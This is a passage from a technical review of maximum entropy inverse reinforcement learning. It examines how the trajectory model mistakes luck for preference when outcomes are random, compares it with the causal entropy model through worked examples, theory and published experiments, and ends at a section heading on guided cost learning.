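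Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, study this problem for methods that match feature averages, which they say include maximum entropy IRL. In their example, an expert always takes the same action, which leads to one of two states with equal chance. If the demonstrations happen to contain too many visits to one state, the learner can match them only by sometimes taking a wrong action there. They prove that exact matching can reduce the return by an amount of order H/√N, where H is the task length and N the number of demonstrations. Their learner has no entropy bonus, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the causal model, but the money example shows the same effect.

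### The luck term

The likelihood of the actions doesn't have this problem in the gamble. It depends only on the 27 decisions to gamble and the 73 decisions to play safe:

27 log p + 73 log(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.27, or m = −0.99, whichever way the coin landed. Choices at only one set of odds cannot determine the difference between w and l.

Gleave and Toyer show where the log-likelihood objective differs from feature matching. The log-likelihood of an action contains the average soft value of the next state under the true dynamics. To derive feature matching, they replace this average with the soft value of the state the demonstrator actually reached. The soft values then cancel from one step to the next, leaving the demonstrated return minus the soft value of the starting state. They warn that the replacement is valid only if the demonstrated transitions follow the true dynamics.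 The transitions in a finite sample may not, although the approximation is reasonable when the sample is large.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact difference. Define the luck of a transition as

δ = V(s') − E[V(s')]

For any set of demonstrations from a fixed start,

dual objective = average log-likelihood of the actions + average total luck

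In the gamble, a win has luck d and a loss has luck −d. The luck from the 18 wins and 9 losses adds up to 9d, or 0.09d per demonstration, which is the term that grew without limit.

When outcomes follow their true probabilities, luck averages to zero for every reward. The two objectives therefore have the same solutions if the observer knows the demonstrator's exact distribution of trajectories. They also agree on any finite sample when outcomes are certain, because δ is then zero at every step. More data doesn't help if someone keeps only the successful demonstrations, because good luck stays overrepresented however large the sample is.

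### Taking the luck out

One remedy is to replace the observed outcomes with their averages. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues point out that the feature constraints can be met if the observed and predicted counts are both computed with the given dynamics. In the gamble example, each of the 27 gambles then counts as half a win and half a loss. The win and loss counts are both 0.135, and a policy that gambles 27% of the time matches them. The same paper uses this idea for games in which the program must also estimate the other players' policies. It matches the features expected from a player's observed actions, because the raw counts may be impossible under the current estimates.

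In longer tasks, a different outcome may lead to a state in which nobody saw the demonstrator act. Swamy and colleagues address this with replay estimation, which requires a simulator with random outcomes. They fit a policy to the observed actions and run it repeatedly in the simulator. They use the simulated features while a run stays in states where the demonstrator's actions are well known, and the raw demonstrations for the rest. This significantly improved the learner's performance on several continuous control tasks.

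In the footnote to their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues suggest refitting the model to counts from its own policy, with a similar aim. Taken literally, this can leave the fit unchanged. In the table row with 14 wins, the first fitted policy gambles 24% of the time and earns −0.24 on average. Running that policy gives −0.24 again, so the second fit is the same as the first. The new counts remove the luck only if they use the demonstrator's observed actions as well as the fitted policy.

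Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can keep the values finite, but it doesn't separate luck from choice. The 2008 paper recommends a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight, and a larger one for features with less certain counts. This is equivalent to letting each count miss its target by up to some amount ε. In the example with separate features, the values still diverge if ε is below 0.045. At ε = 0.05, the fit settles at w = 0 and l = −1.89. If the wins and losses are swapped, it settles at w = −1.89 and l = 0, so the coin flips still determine which outcome gets a negative value.

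Maximising the action likelihood removes the effect of luck directly, but the optimisation can be harder. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step example with states x and y. The agent starts in x, where action a leads to y for certain and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. In the second step, a gives a reward of θx in x or θy in y, and b gives no reward. In the only demonstration, the agent takes b, lands in y and takes a.

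| θx | θy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.48 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, but its value is higher than both, so the function isn't convex. The usual guarantee that a search finds the best weights therefore doesn't apply. This example still has no false optimum where a search could get stuck, because raising θx always improves the likelihood. The negative of the dual objective is convex on any sample, even when luck pushes its solution in the wrong direction.

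The two objectives also agree on every sample if the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability under some policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that every state then has a soft value of zero, so no outcome is lucky. Feature matching then amounts to fitting a policy directly to the observed actions. But such a reward has no separate values for winning and losing, so it can't predict what the demonstrator would do if the odds changed.

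### How much data does luck cost?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove how quickly feature matching improves with the number of demonstrations, n. They assume that the observer knows the dynamics and that the demonstrations are independent and of fixed length. They also assume that the reward is linear in bounded features, with bounded weights, and that any change in the weights changes the predicted behaviour. Once n is large enough, two errors shrink in proportion to 1/n with high probability. One is the squared error in the weights, where weights with more influence on behaviour count more. The other is the amount by which the KL divergence from the demonstrator's trajectory distribution to the learner's exceeds the smallest divergence that any allowed reward can achieve.

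Earlier bounds on the excess risk shrank only as 1/√n, so halving them took four times as many demonstrations, while halving the new bound takes twice as many. The new result doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state or the demonstrator to follow the causal model. If the demonstrator doesn't follow the model, the learned weights approach the best fit, which isn't necessarily a true reward. The new result is compatible with the 1/√N result of Swamy and colleagues because theirs concerns lost return and this one concerns squared error.

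The size of the error depends on an effective dimension. If the demonstrator follows the causal model at the reward scale used here, this is

number of weights + a term for the variance caused by random outcomes

For the action likelihood, the effective dimension is the number of weights, which is 1 in the money example. For feature matching, the coin adds another 12.3. In large samples, feature matching therefore needs about 13 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. With 100 demonstrations and a true θ of 1, the formulas suggest typical errors in θ of about 0.82 for feature matching and 0.23 for the action likelihood.

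In the example with separate win and loss features, raising w and lowering l by the same amount doesn't change the probability of gambling. This violates the assumption that every change in the weights affects behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's remedy ignores directions in weight space that have no effect on behaviour, which sets both w and l to −0.99 and stops the runaway. It can't remove the effect of luck on θ in the money example, because θ does affect behaviour.

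When outcomes are certain and the model is correct, the paper proves that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights, and that its own bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors. When outcomes are random, a gap remains, which its authors expect the action likelihood to close, though they have not proved the corresponding bound on its weights. The paper does prove that the likelihood's trajectory distribution approaches the demonstrator's at nearly the 1/n rate, provided the program finds the best weights. Because the likelihood is generally nonconvex, it is still unknown whether any entropy-based IRL algorithm can both use the data optimally and run efficiently, even in problems with few states. The paper is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much this matters in practice.

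### When the odds are unknown too

So far, the observer has known that the coin is fair. An observer who estimates the odds from the same 27 gambles would put the chance of winning at 18/27, or two thirds. The feature counts are now achievable, because a policy that gambles 27% of the time would win 18 times and lose 9 times in 100. But the luck has moved from the counts into the odds. If the observer knows that l = −4, the fit has to satisfy

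(2/3)w + (1/3)(−4) = −0.99

which gives w = 0.51. With the fair coin, the same choices give w = 2.01. The gamble appears to have better odds than it does, so the demonstrator's caution looks like a lack of interest in winning. Switching to the action likelihood doesn't help, since it uses the same wrong odds to value the gamble.

*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds this kind of error by extending an earlier single-agent result to several agents. The part of the bound due to the dynamics is the sum, over next states, of the error in each probability times the size of that state's value. For the gamble, both probabilities are off by one sixth, so this part is (2 + 4)/6 = 1, ignoring discounting. Lowering the reward for gambling by 1 would offset the mistaken odds. However, the result guarantees only that some reward this close to the true one is compatible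 with the estimates, and a fitting program may return a different one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the reward error into errors in the estimated policy and in the estimated action values, so existing guarantees for either kind of estimate carry over to the reward. The bound multiplies the policy error by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and requires the demonstrations to cover the relevant states and actions well enough.

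A small error in the dynamics can also accumulate over a long task. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a causal-model learner whose dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. They prove that the mismatch changes the learner's return by at most

γ · Rmax · D / (1 − γ)²

Rmax is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total difference in next-state probabilities for any state and action. When γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the bound allows a change of 99 Rmax, while the largest possible return is 100 Rmax. The bound also applies to a learner that first builds a simulator from data. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so no general guarantee of this form can be much better, although a typical problem may be less sensitive. They propose training the learner against the worst dynamics within a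 chosen distance of its own.

Wrong dynamics can make the feature constraints impossible to meet even with unlimited demonstrations. Viano and colleagues test for this by checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution. The test doesn't require the solution's action probabilities to be between 0 and 1, so it can pass even when no policy meets the constraints. Suppose two actions reach a good state with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 in the learner's model, but the demonstrator reached it 70% of the time. The equations have a solution, but it gives the first action probability −0.5 and the second 1.5.

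## What have experiments measured?

Few experiments compare the trajectory model with the causal model on the same data when outcomes are random. Their results favour the causal model, but the experiments are small or change other parts of the method at the same time. The numbers that look worst for the 2008 method come from a study that did not include the causal model, and they mostly reflect how the 2008 algorithm computes its gradient.

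### Pursuit and evasion

Ziebart and colleagues ran the most direct test in their 2010 paper. Three simulated agents take turns moving around a four-by-four grid. Each agent has a mobility between 0.2 and 1, which is the probability that an attempted move succeeds. It also has a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the other two, so it may chase one and flee the other. The agents carry on after they meet. An observer who knows the mobilities and the moves so far has to predict each agent's next actions.

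The researchers drew mobilities and utilities at random for six settings. For each setting, they computed optimal policies over a range of planning horizons, assuming that every agent knew the others' utilities and future policies. They then made the behaviour less regular by picking a horizon at random before each action. Each setting had five training trajectories of 40 steps and one test trajectory. Even in this small game, certain policies produced surprising behaviour, such as an evader escaping by helping its pursuer corner a second evader that the pursuer prefers.

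The causal model was compared with a "latent CRF", a version of the conditional random field, which is a standard statistical model for sequences. Like the 2008 method, the latent CRF sums over future states and uses the backup log E[exp V].

The comparison uses perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the average log-probability that a model gave to the actions the agents actually took. A perplexity of 3 means the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely actions, so lower is better. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign and the exponential, but the caption of the results plot treats lower values as better.)

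Ziebart and colleagues report that the causal model "consistently outperforms" the latent CRF. Their evidence is a scatter plot of the two models' perplexities for the three agents in the six settings. They give no table, so readers can only estimate the size of the advantage from the plot. Each setting has just one test trajectory.

The range of mobilities makes this a demanding test. Suppose an agent has one chance to reach a neighbouring square that is worth 5 more than its own. With a mobility of 1, trying to move gains 5 under either model. With a mobility of 0.2, the average gain is 1, but the trajectory model's backup calculates a gain of log(0.8 + 0.2e⁵), or 3.4. The paper doesn't break the results down by mobility, so it doesn't show whether the causal model's advantage grows as moves become less reliable.

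The latent CRF still did worse after training, probably because one set of utilities had to explain choices at many different odds. In the pursuit game, the chance of reaching another agent changes as the agents move around. Fitting can hide the trajectory model's error when all the choices have the same odds. If we fit both models to the original fair-coin gamble, both predict the right amount of gambling and have a perplexity of 1.79. But if we fit them to the 50% and 90% gambles together, the causal model's perplexity is 1.72 and the trajectory model's is 1.94 (using the exact likelihood), barely better than the 2 from random guessing.

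The simulated agents maximised their average utility at the true odds, so the causal model treated chance correctly by design. The test doesn't show whether people treat chance that way. The causal model predicted better even though it modelled the agents' inconsistency as exponential choice, when it actually came from their changing horizons.

The same paper has two other experiments with random outcomes, but neither includes the trajectory model. In one, Ziebart and colleagues used the causal model and five imperfect 100-step flights to learn a cost function for hovering a simulated helicopter. The resulting controller did better than one from maximum margin planning, a method that selects a reward to make the demonstrations optimal. In the other, the causal model predicted a simulated mechanic's tests and repairs better than a model based only on how often each action had occurred before,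 even with a tenth of the training data.

### Crossing a frozen lake

Snoswell and colleagues tested several ways of fitting Equation 4 on FrozenLake, a small game in which a player crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In the usual version, each move is equally likely to go in the intended direction, 90 degrees to its left, or 90 degrees to its right.

Caution helps because moves can slip. On the standard four-by-four map, one square on the left edge has a hole directly to its right. The best move there is to walk into the edge, because the player then stays put or slides up or down, and can't fall into the hole. Even with moves like this, the best policy reaches the goal with a probability of only 14/17, or about 82%.

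The researchers used 50 demonstrations and repeated the experiment 50 times. They scored each method by its inverse learning error, which compares the best policy for the learned reward with the best policy for the true reward. Each policy has a list of values, which are the amounts of true reward it would earn on average from each state, and the error is the distance between the two lists. It is zero if the learned reward leads to optimal behaviour from every state, even if the learned and true rewards are very different. Its size depends on the number of states and the scale of the rewards, so it is useful only for comparing methods on the same task.

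| Method | Inverse learning error |
|---|---|
| Exact inference for Equation 4 | 55.2 ± 18.3 |
| 2008 algorithm | 634.0 |
| 2010 revision of the 2008 algorithm | 596.7 |

The revision in the last row comes from an updated version of the 2008 paper, not from the causal entropy paper of the same year. According to the appendix by Snoswell and colleagues, it made minor changes to how terminal states are handled and left the gradients inexact. This is consistent with the small improvement of about 6%.

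All three methods assume Equation 4, so they share its risk-seeking bias. Exact inference nevertheless has an error about 91% lower than the 2008 algorithm's. Most of the 2008 algorithm's error on a slippery lake must therefore come from its approximate gradients rather than from this bias. Those gradients combine a policy from Equation 4 with visit frequencies from the true dynamics.

The study has no causal baseline, so it can't show how much of the remaining 55.2 comes from Equation 4. One clue is that the exact method's error fell to zero only when the researchers removed the unsuccessful episodes, about 18% of the total. We would expect an optimal player to fail at that rate on the standard map, so the failures appear to be due to chance rather than poor play.

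One reading is that Equation 4 was mistaking luck for preference. Under that model, a fall is evidence that the demonstrator found the hole attractive, and removing the falls removes the evidence. The gamble behaves similarly if the observer knows that a win is worth +2. The exact fit to all the demonstrations gave a loss a value of +0.38, but without the losing episodes that value falls without limit, and an ordinary planner refuses the bad gamble. (The planner then also refuses the good gamble with a 90% chance of winning, so dropping the losses doesn't recover the true reward.)

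Snoswell and colleagues don't make this claim, and other explanations are possible. For example, a failed episode never reaches the goal, so it may be less informative about where the goal is. Fitting the causal model to the same unfiltered demonstrations would help separate these explanations. Filtering the demonstrations first would overrepresent good luck and make the comparison unfair.

The study also applies the exact algorithm to a large set of taxi trips in Porto. This tests whether the algorithm can handle real data on that scale. But the road model is deterministic, as in the Pittsburgh study, so there is no luck for Equation 4 to exaggerate and the Porto result provides no evidence about this bias.

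### Learning what a demonstrator avoids

In related work, the observer already knows the reward and tries to infer the demonstrator's constraints, meaning the states it must not enter or the actions it must not take. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) infers them with the 2008 model. Forbidding a state removes every trajectory through it from the partition function, which makes the remaining trajectories more likely. The method picks the constraint that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

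When actions have random outcomes, a demonstrator can enter a forbidden state by accident. Suppose each of 100 demonstrations passes a forbidden square once, with a 1.4% chance of slipping into it. The chance that at least one demonstration enters the square is 76%. If one does, a method that requires every demonstration to respect the constraint would classify the square as allowed.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replace the 2008 likelihood with the causal one and absolute prohibitions with chance constraints. A chance constraint rules out an action only if its probability of leading to the forbidden state exceeds a threshold. The demonstrator's decision to take a small risk can then be acceptable even if the outcome is bad.

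Their experiment uses a simulated grid on which the agent can move in eight directions and tries to keep its route short. Each move has a 10% chance of slipping, which sends the agent in one of the other seven directions at random. The researchers generated 100 demonstrations from an agent that follows the causal model, and set the threshold for every state at 0.25. Aiming at a forbidden square succeeds 90% of the time, so the constraint bans it. The chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction is only 1.4%, so the agent is allowed to walk right beside the square. At this noise level, the constraint mostly restricts where the agent aims, so the experiment is a weak test of how the method handles risk.

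The algorithm adds one constraint at a time. McPherson and colleagues say that it had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step. The first three additions greatly increased the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The sixth addition, on the boundary of the area that the demonstrations covered, was wrong. The algorithm also missed true constraints outside that area, so the claim of recovery applies only to constraints close enough to the agent's routes to affect the data.

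The paper gives no error rates and doesn't run the earlier non-causal method on the same demonstrations. Its experiment shows that the causal method can work when the demonstrator follows the causal model, but not how much worse the earlier method would have done. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still presents the causal version as an effective way to extend constraint inference to random environments. The theoretical argument for this claim is strong, but the experiment adds little support.

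### Increasing the noise

Direct comparisons that vary the amount of randomness are rare, even among studies from 2022 onwards. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It extends causal constraint learning to continuous states and actions, which the method of McPherson and colleagues can't handle because its running time grows with the cube of the number of states.

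Baert and colleagues run a grid experiment in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden squares. With some probability, the agent moves to a random neighbouring square regardless of its action. They raise this probability and measure how much reward the learned policy collects and how often it breaks a constraint, averaging over five runs. They compare their causal method with two existing methods based on the 2008 principle and with an adversarial method that trains a classifier to recognise permitted behaviour.

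As the noise increased, the causal method lost a little reward and broke slightly more constraints. The two methods based on the 2008 principle did well at low noise but failed at higher levels. The theory predicts this, since the two models agree when nothing is random. This pattern is better evidence than a comparison at one noise level, because a method that was worse overall should also have struggled at low noise. The adversarial method always collected the most reward, but it did so by ignoring the constraints.

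Baert and colleagues also tested the methods on a driving task built from recordings of traffic on German highways, where other drivers make the outcomes unpredictable. The causal method performed much better, which they attribute to the randomness of traffic.

The same paper's results with simulated robots make that explanation less certain. These robots have deterministic dynamics, so random outcomes cannot bias the trajectory model. The causal method still earned more reward and broke fewer constraints than its rivals with three of the robots, so most of that advantage must come from something else. The methods are separate published systems that differ in more than their likelihoods, and such differences can have a large effect. With the simulated swimmer, the causal method's violation rate ranged from 0.002 to 0.33 when only the weight on entropy changed.

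To isolate the effect of the behaviour model, an experiment would have to keep the demonstrations, features and optimiser the same and change only the likelihood and the calculations that follow from it. It could then repeat the comparison at each noise level and test the learned rewards under new outcome probabilities. RiskyPath would be a good first test, since Freire and colleagues included it in *DERAIL* to check for this error.

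## When is the trajectory model harmless, or even right?

Ziebart and colleagues justified Equation 4 partly by assuming that randomness has "a limited effect on behavior", but they didn't define the phrase. The amount of noise in the transitions is a poor measure of this effect, because noise matters only if it changes how the actions compare with each other. Let g(a) be the error in the backup for action a:

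g(a) = log E[exp V(s')] − E[V(s')]

If the trajectory and causal models agree on the values of the next states, then the trajectory model's odds of choosing a over b are the causal model's odds multiplied by exp(g(a) − g(b)). In the gamble, g is 2.31 for gambling and 0 for playing safe, so the odds of gambling are about ten times too high. If g is the same for every action in a state, the trajectory model's action probabilities there are right.

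### When the error cancels

In the simplest case, g = 0 for every action in every state, and the two models agree completely. This requires all of an action's possible next states to have the same soft value, as when a visitor presses a button and either of two identical lifts arrives. The states don't have to look alike. A corridor with one door worth 1 has the same soft value as a corridor with two doors worth about 0.31 each.

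The errors can also be large but equal. Suppose a driver must choose between two routes, with rewards 0 and −1, before knowing the weather. It rains on 30% of days, and rain lowers the reward by 3 on either route. Then g is 0.56 for both routes, so both models predict the better route 73% of the time.

But the errors don't cancel if rain affects only some of the options. Suppose the driver first decides whether to drive or take a train, and rain doesn't affect the train. The soft value of driving is 0.56 too high and the train's is correct, so the trajectory model's odds of driving are 1.76 times the correct odds. Equation 4 also predicts rain on only 2% of drives. If the cost of rain is unknown, maximizing the exact likelihood therefore gives an estimate of zero, even though the model predicts the choice of route correctly.

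A little noise can matter a great deal when a rare outcome is very valuable. Suppose one action usually leads to a state worth 0 but has a 1% chance of reaching one worth 10, and another action is worth 0.5 for certain. The risky action's average value is 0.1, so the causal model chooses it 40% of the time. The trajectory model values it at 5.4 and chooses it 99.3% of the time. A rare outcome with probability ε starts to dominate the backup when its advantage over the usual outcome exceeds log(1/ε), which is only 4.6 for a 1% chance. A 1% chance of a disaster would produce an equally large error only if the disaster were worth about −530.

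These conditions depend on the soft values, so nobody can check them before knowing the reward. Checking them afterwards with the learned reward is also unreliable. In the fair gamble, fitting with the exact likelihood gave both outcomes a reward of −1, which made g zero for both actions. The fitted model would pass the check because the fit had removed the difference between winning and losing.

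### Demonstrators who can change the odds

Equation 4 describes an agent that can change the probability of each outcome but incurs a penalty for doing so, and some agents have this kind of control. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) studies a controller that starts from "passive dynamics", the way the system moves without any control. The controller can impose any other transition probabilities, as long as it doesn't make an impossible transition possible. Its penalty is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the passive ones, plus a penalty for each state it visits. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that the KL penalty is necessary because the controller would otherwise jump to the state with the lowest penalty.

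The optimal controller produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to

(passive probability of the trajectory) · exp(−total state cost)

If actions under the passive dynamics are uniformly random, outcomes follow P(s'|s,a), and every state has the same number of actions, this is Equation 4 with costs written as negative rewards.

Suppose the demonstrator in the gamble could load the coin, subject to this penalty. In 1,000 demonstrations, it would play safe about 213 times, win 785 times and lose twice. Maximizing the exact likelihood of Equation 4 would then recover the true values of +2 and −4. The causal model would be wrong here. Fitting it to the action choices would put the average of the two values at 1.31 instead of −1, because the model leaves out the loading and so explains the frequent gambling by the prizes alone.

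An observer who knows the passive odds can tell these demonstrators apart without knowing the reward. A demonstrator who wins almost every toss of a supposedly fair coin has some control over it. In an ordinary Markov decision process, P(s'|s,a) already includes everything the agent does to influence the outcome, so if the demonstrator has extra control, the observer's list of actions is incomplete.

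Control of this kind is more natural in continuous movement. Dvijotham and Todorov show that a similar problem describes a system in which a control signal u and random noise act on the same variables, and the cost of control is u² divided by twice the noise variance. They call it "unusual" that the control cost falls as the noise grows, but say that rescaling the state costs can compensate for this. The requirement that noise and control act in the same space is more restrictive. A boat may meet it if its motor can push against the wind, but a card game doesn't, because the player can't influence which card comes next.

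In the earlier example of steering in gusty wind, Equation 4 lowered the penalty for aiming 3 units off target from 4.5 to 0.9, as if a lucky gust would correct the error. A boat with a suitable motor can make that correction itself. When the noise variance is 4, the boat pushes back 2.4 units, with a penalty of 0.72 for using the motor and 0.18 for the remaining 0.6 units. The total is again 0.9.

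Dvijotham and Todorov also show that the deterministic formula from 2008 corresponds to the case of their problem where the passive dynamics are uniform. They criticise this restriction because physical systems often have useful passive dynamics, such as the natural swing of a leg. Equation 4 avoids the restriction by including the transition probabilities.

One of Dvijotham and Todorov's experiments suggests that assuming the agent has more control than it does can be fairly harmless. They built grid worlds with obstacles in which each action reaches the intended neighbouring square with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to one of the other neighbours at random. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy for an ordinary decision process and had no control over the slips, but they inferred its costs with a model in which the agent controls every transition. The resulting policy's cost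 was 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and only 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40. Maximum entropy IRL gave the same result but took about 20 times as long.

We would expect this if the errors nearly cancel. Every action in these grids is equally noisy, and neighbouring squares tend to have similar values. The algorithms also received the demonstrator's exact visit frequencies, so sampling error couldn't affect the fit. The result is weak evidence about tasks with a rare large reward or a cliff beside the path.

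### Demonstrators who like risk

A demonstrator with no control over the coin could still value the gamble the way the trajectory model does. In economics, a utility function turns each return into a number that measures how much the agent values it, and the agent maximises the average of these numbers. With the exponential utility exp(kR) and a positive k, the value of a gamble is the certainty equivalent from earlier, (1/k) · log E[exp(kR)]. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) uses the same formula and attributes the term to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. The sign convention varies. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) puts a minus sign in the exponent, so its positive values mean caution. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies the certainty equivalent one step at a time and scores an action by

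r + (γ/k) · log E[exp(k·V(s'))]

With k = 1 and no discounting, this is the trajectory model's backup.

Suppose the demonstrator values the gamble at 1.31 for this reason and chooses with the usual exponential probabilities. It then gambles 79% of the time and loses half of those gambles, as Algorithm 1 predicts with the true rewards. Equation 4 is still wrong, because it predicts that almost every gamble wins. If the observer knows that a loss is worth −4, Algorithm 1 correctly gives a win a value of 2, while maximizing the exact likelihood gives 0.27. The approximate version of the 2008 method therefore suits a demonstrator who likes risk but can't control the coin, and the exact version suits one who can.

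Even for risk-seekers, the trajectory model is limited by using one number for both consistency and taste for risk. If an agent has a separate scale α for its consistency, it takes the gamble with the following probabilities:

| Taste for risk, k | Value of the gamble | Probability at α = 1 | Probability at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (cautious) | −3.31 | 0.04 | 0.00000007 |
| 0 (neutral) | −1.00 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
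| 1 (risk-seeking) | 1.31 | 0.79 | 0.999 |
| 5 (very risk-seeking) | 1.86 | 0.87 | 0.9999 |

The trajectory model requires α = k, so it can produce only 0.79 and 0.9999 from this table. The causal model always has k = 0. A negative k doesn't help the trajectory model describe a cautious agent, because α is then negative too and the agent prefers whatever it values least. At α = k = −1, the modelled agent gambles 96% of the time. *Beyond Expectation* warns about the same problem in planning, where maximising the scaled score for a negative k minimises the certainty equivalent.

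*Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) represents a task as a tree of decisions and chance events, and gives each branching point its own version of k. If the same reward-minus-KL objective applies to the whole trajectory, every branching point gets the same number, whether the agent or chance decides what happens there. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the possible combinations, including two that Equation 4 excludes. In both, the agent has a positive number for its own choices. The number for chance can be zero, which gives the ordinary average, or strongly negative, which makes the agent plan for the worst.

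### Inferring the attitude to risk

The causal model can't describe a cautious person either, if the rewards are known. Suppose someone usually refuses a fair coin flip that wins 3 or loses 2. The average is +0.5, so the causal model predicts acceptance more than half the time at any positive reward scale. The trajectory model predicts an even higher rate. If the rewards are unknown, a fitted model can account for the refusals by overestimating the loss, but its predictions may then be wrong when the odds change. Some researchers therefore infer the attitude to risk from the demonstrations.

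*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) uses coherent risk measures, which value a gamble by its worst average over a set of possible odds. Equation 4 also changes the odds, but in the agent's favour. In the paper's experiment, ten people in a driving simulator followed a car as closely as they could without hitting it. The car chose a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds with fixed probabilities. One minute of each person's driving served as training data and another as the test.

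Compared with a maximum entropy model that used the ordinary average, the risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicted following distance by up to 22.0% and the error in relative speed by up to 23.1%. Both errors fell by about 11% on average across the ten drivers. For one driver who seemed neutral about risk, the distance error fell by 2.6% and the speed error rose by 0.3%. The driver with the largest improvement stayed about six car lengths back and behaved as if the leader would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, although the true probability was 0.3. Equation 4 would put the probability below 0.3 if braking made things worse for the driver, but the researchers didn't test Equation 4. They also didn't tell the drivers the true probabilities, so some of the caution may reflect uncertainty about the odds.

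Singh and colleagues also argue that changing the reward can't substitute for a risk measure. They describe the two models' weights for that driver as extremely similar, although the risk-sensitive model's weight on getting too close to the leader was about twice as large. The better argument is that the risk-neutral model still predicted worse, even though its weights on the same features could take any values.

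They avoid exponential utility partly because a little caution about moderate stakes implies extreme caution about large ones. For example, an agent with exponential utility that refuses a fair coin flip to win $110 or lose $100 must also refuse any fair coin flip that could lose $800, however large the prize. The trajectory model has the opposite problem, since no penalty is large enough to stop the agent from gambling.

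In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) represent what an agent wants with a reward and its attitude to risk with a utility function of the total return. The agent is risk-seeking if the utility curve gets steeper as returns grow, and cautious if it flattens. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility doesn't affect optimal behaviour when outcomes are certain, so demonstrations in a deterministic environment can't reveal it. Even with random outcomes, demonstrations from one environment are generally consistent with many utilities, some of which give wrong predictions in other environments. Demonstrations from several environments narrow the possibilities. Their method for learning the utility assumes that the reward is known, and they leave the harder problem of learning both for later.

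They also point out that attitudes to risk can depend on past earnings. Someone with €1,000 in hand may prefer a chance at €150 to a sure €50, while someone with nothing takes the €50. Exponential utility can't represent this change, because past earnings multiply the utility of every option by the same factor. The trajectory model therefore makes the same choice in both cases.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as random and learn its whole distribution. Matching average returns can't distinguish two rewards with the same mean but different spreads, so they compare the full distributions of returns. They prove that the number of iterations their algorithm needs grows in proportion to 1/ε² as the error tolerance ε shrinks. The user chooses the attitude to risk before each run, so the method can allow for caution but doesn't infer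 how cautious the demonstrator is. The default setting emphasises the worst 5% of returns, which would give our gamble a value of −4.

### The defence of Equation 4

Snoswell and colleagues defend the trajectory model on more general grounds, with a derivation that doesn't need a constant Z. The derivation solves the same problem as Dvijotham and Todorov's controller, so it supports Equation 4 for a demonstrator with that kind of control, but it doesn't show that other demonstrators have that control.

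The trajectory model's negative log-likelihood is convex, but so is the causal model's dual objective, and convexity doesn't correct a wrong model.

Their third argument connects the model to relative entropy IRL, which keeps the trajectory distribution close to one produced by a baseline policy. The two methods have the same form but different reference distributions. If the baseline policy chooses uniformly among the same number of actions at every step and all trajectories have the same length, it gives every sequence of actions the same probability. This constant probability cancels, so the methods coincide. The connection is useful for comparing algorithms, but it isn't independent support for Equation 4, because fitting can change the odds of random outcomes in both methods.

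Snoswell and colleagues also remark that the trajectory distribution can be read as a non-stationary policy, whose action probabilities may change between time steps. This is correct when outcomes are certain, since an agent with one step left may need to act differently from an agent with ten. It generally fails when outcomes are random. The gamble has only one decision, so letting the policy change over time makes no difference. Under any policy, winning and losing the gamble are equally likely, but Equation 4 gives them probabilities of 0.785 and 0.002.

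A policy can produce Equation 4's distribution only if the tilted dynamics match the true dynamics after every action the agent might take. This requires each action's possible next states to have equal soft values, as with the identical lifts. Equal errors across actions aren't enough. In the rain example, the trajectory model gives the right route, but it puts the chance of rain at 2%, and no choice of route can lower the true chance from 30%.

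Another mismatch remains even when outcomes are certain. Snoswell and colleagues acknowledge that people use the learned reward with stationary policies, which choose the same way in a given state however much time remains. A reward that explains the demonstrations when choices can depend on the time left may not lead to the same behaviour under a stationary policy.

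## Which later methods carry the same assumption?

The 2008 and 2010 algorithms visit every state and need to know the transition probabilities. A robot arm has too many states for that, so later methods estimate the same quantities from sampled trajectories. Gleave and Toyer derive two of these methods, guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, for deterministic environments. When outcomes are random, guided cost learning has the same error as the trajectory model. Adversarial IRL can still imitate the demonstrator, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the right reward.

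### Guided cost learning

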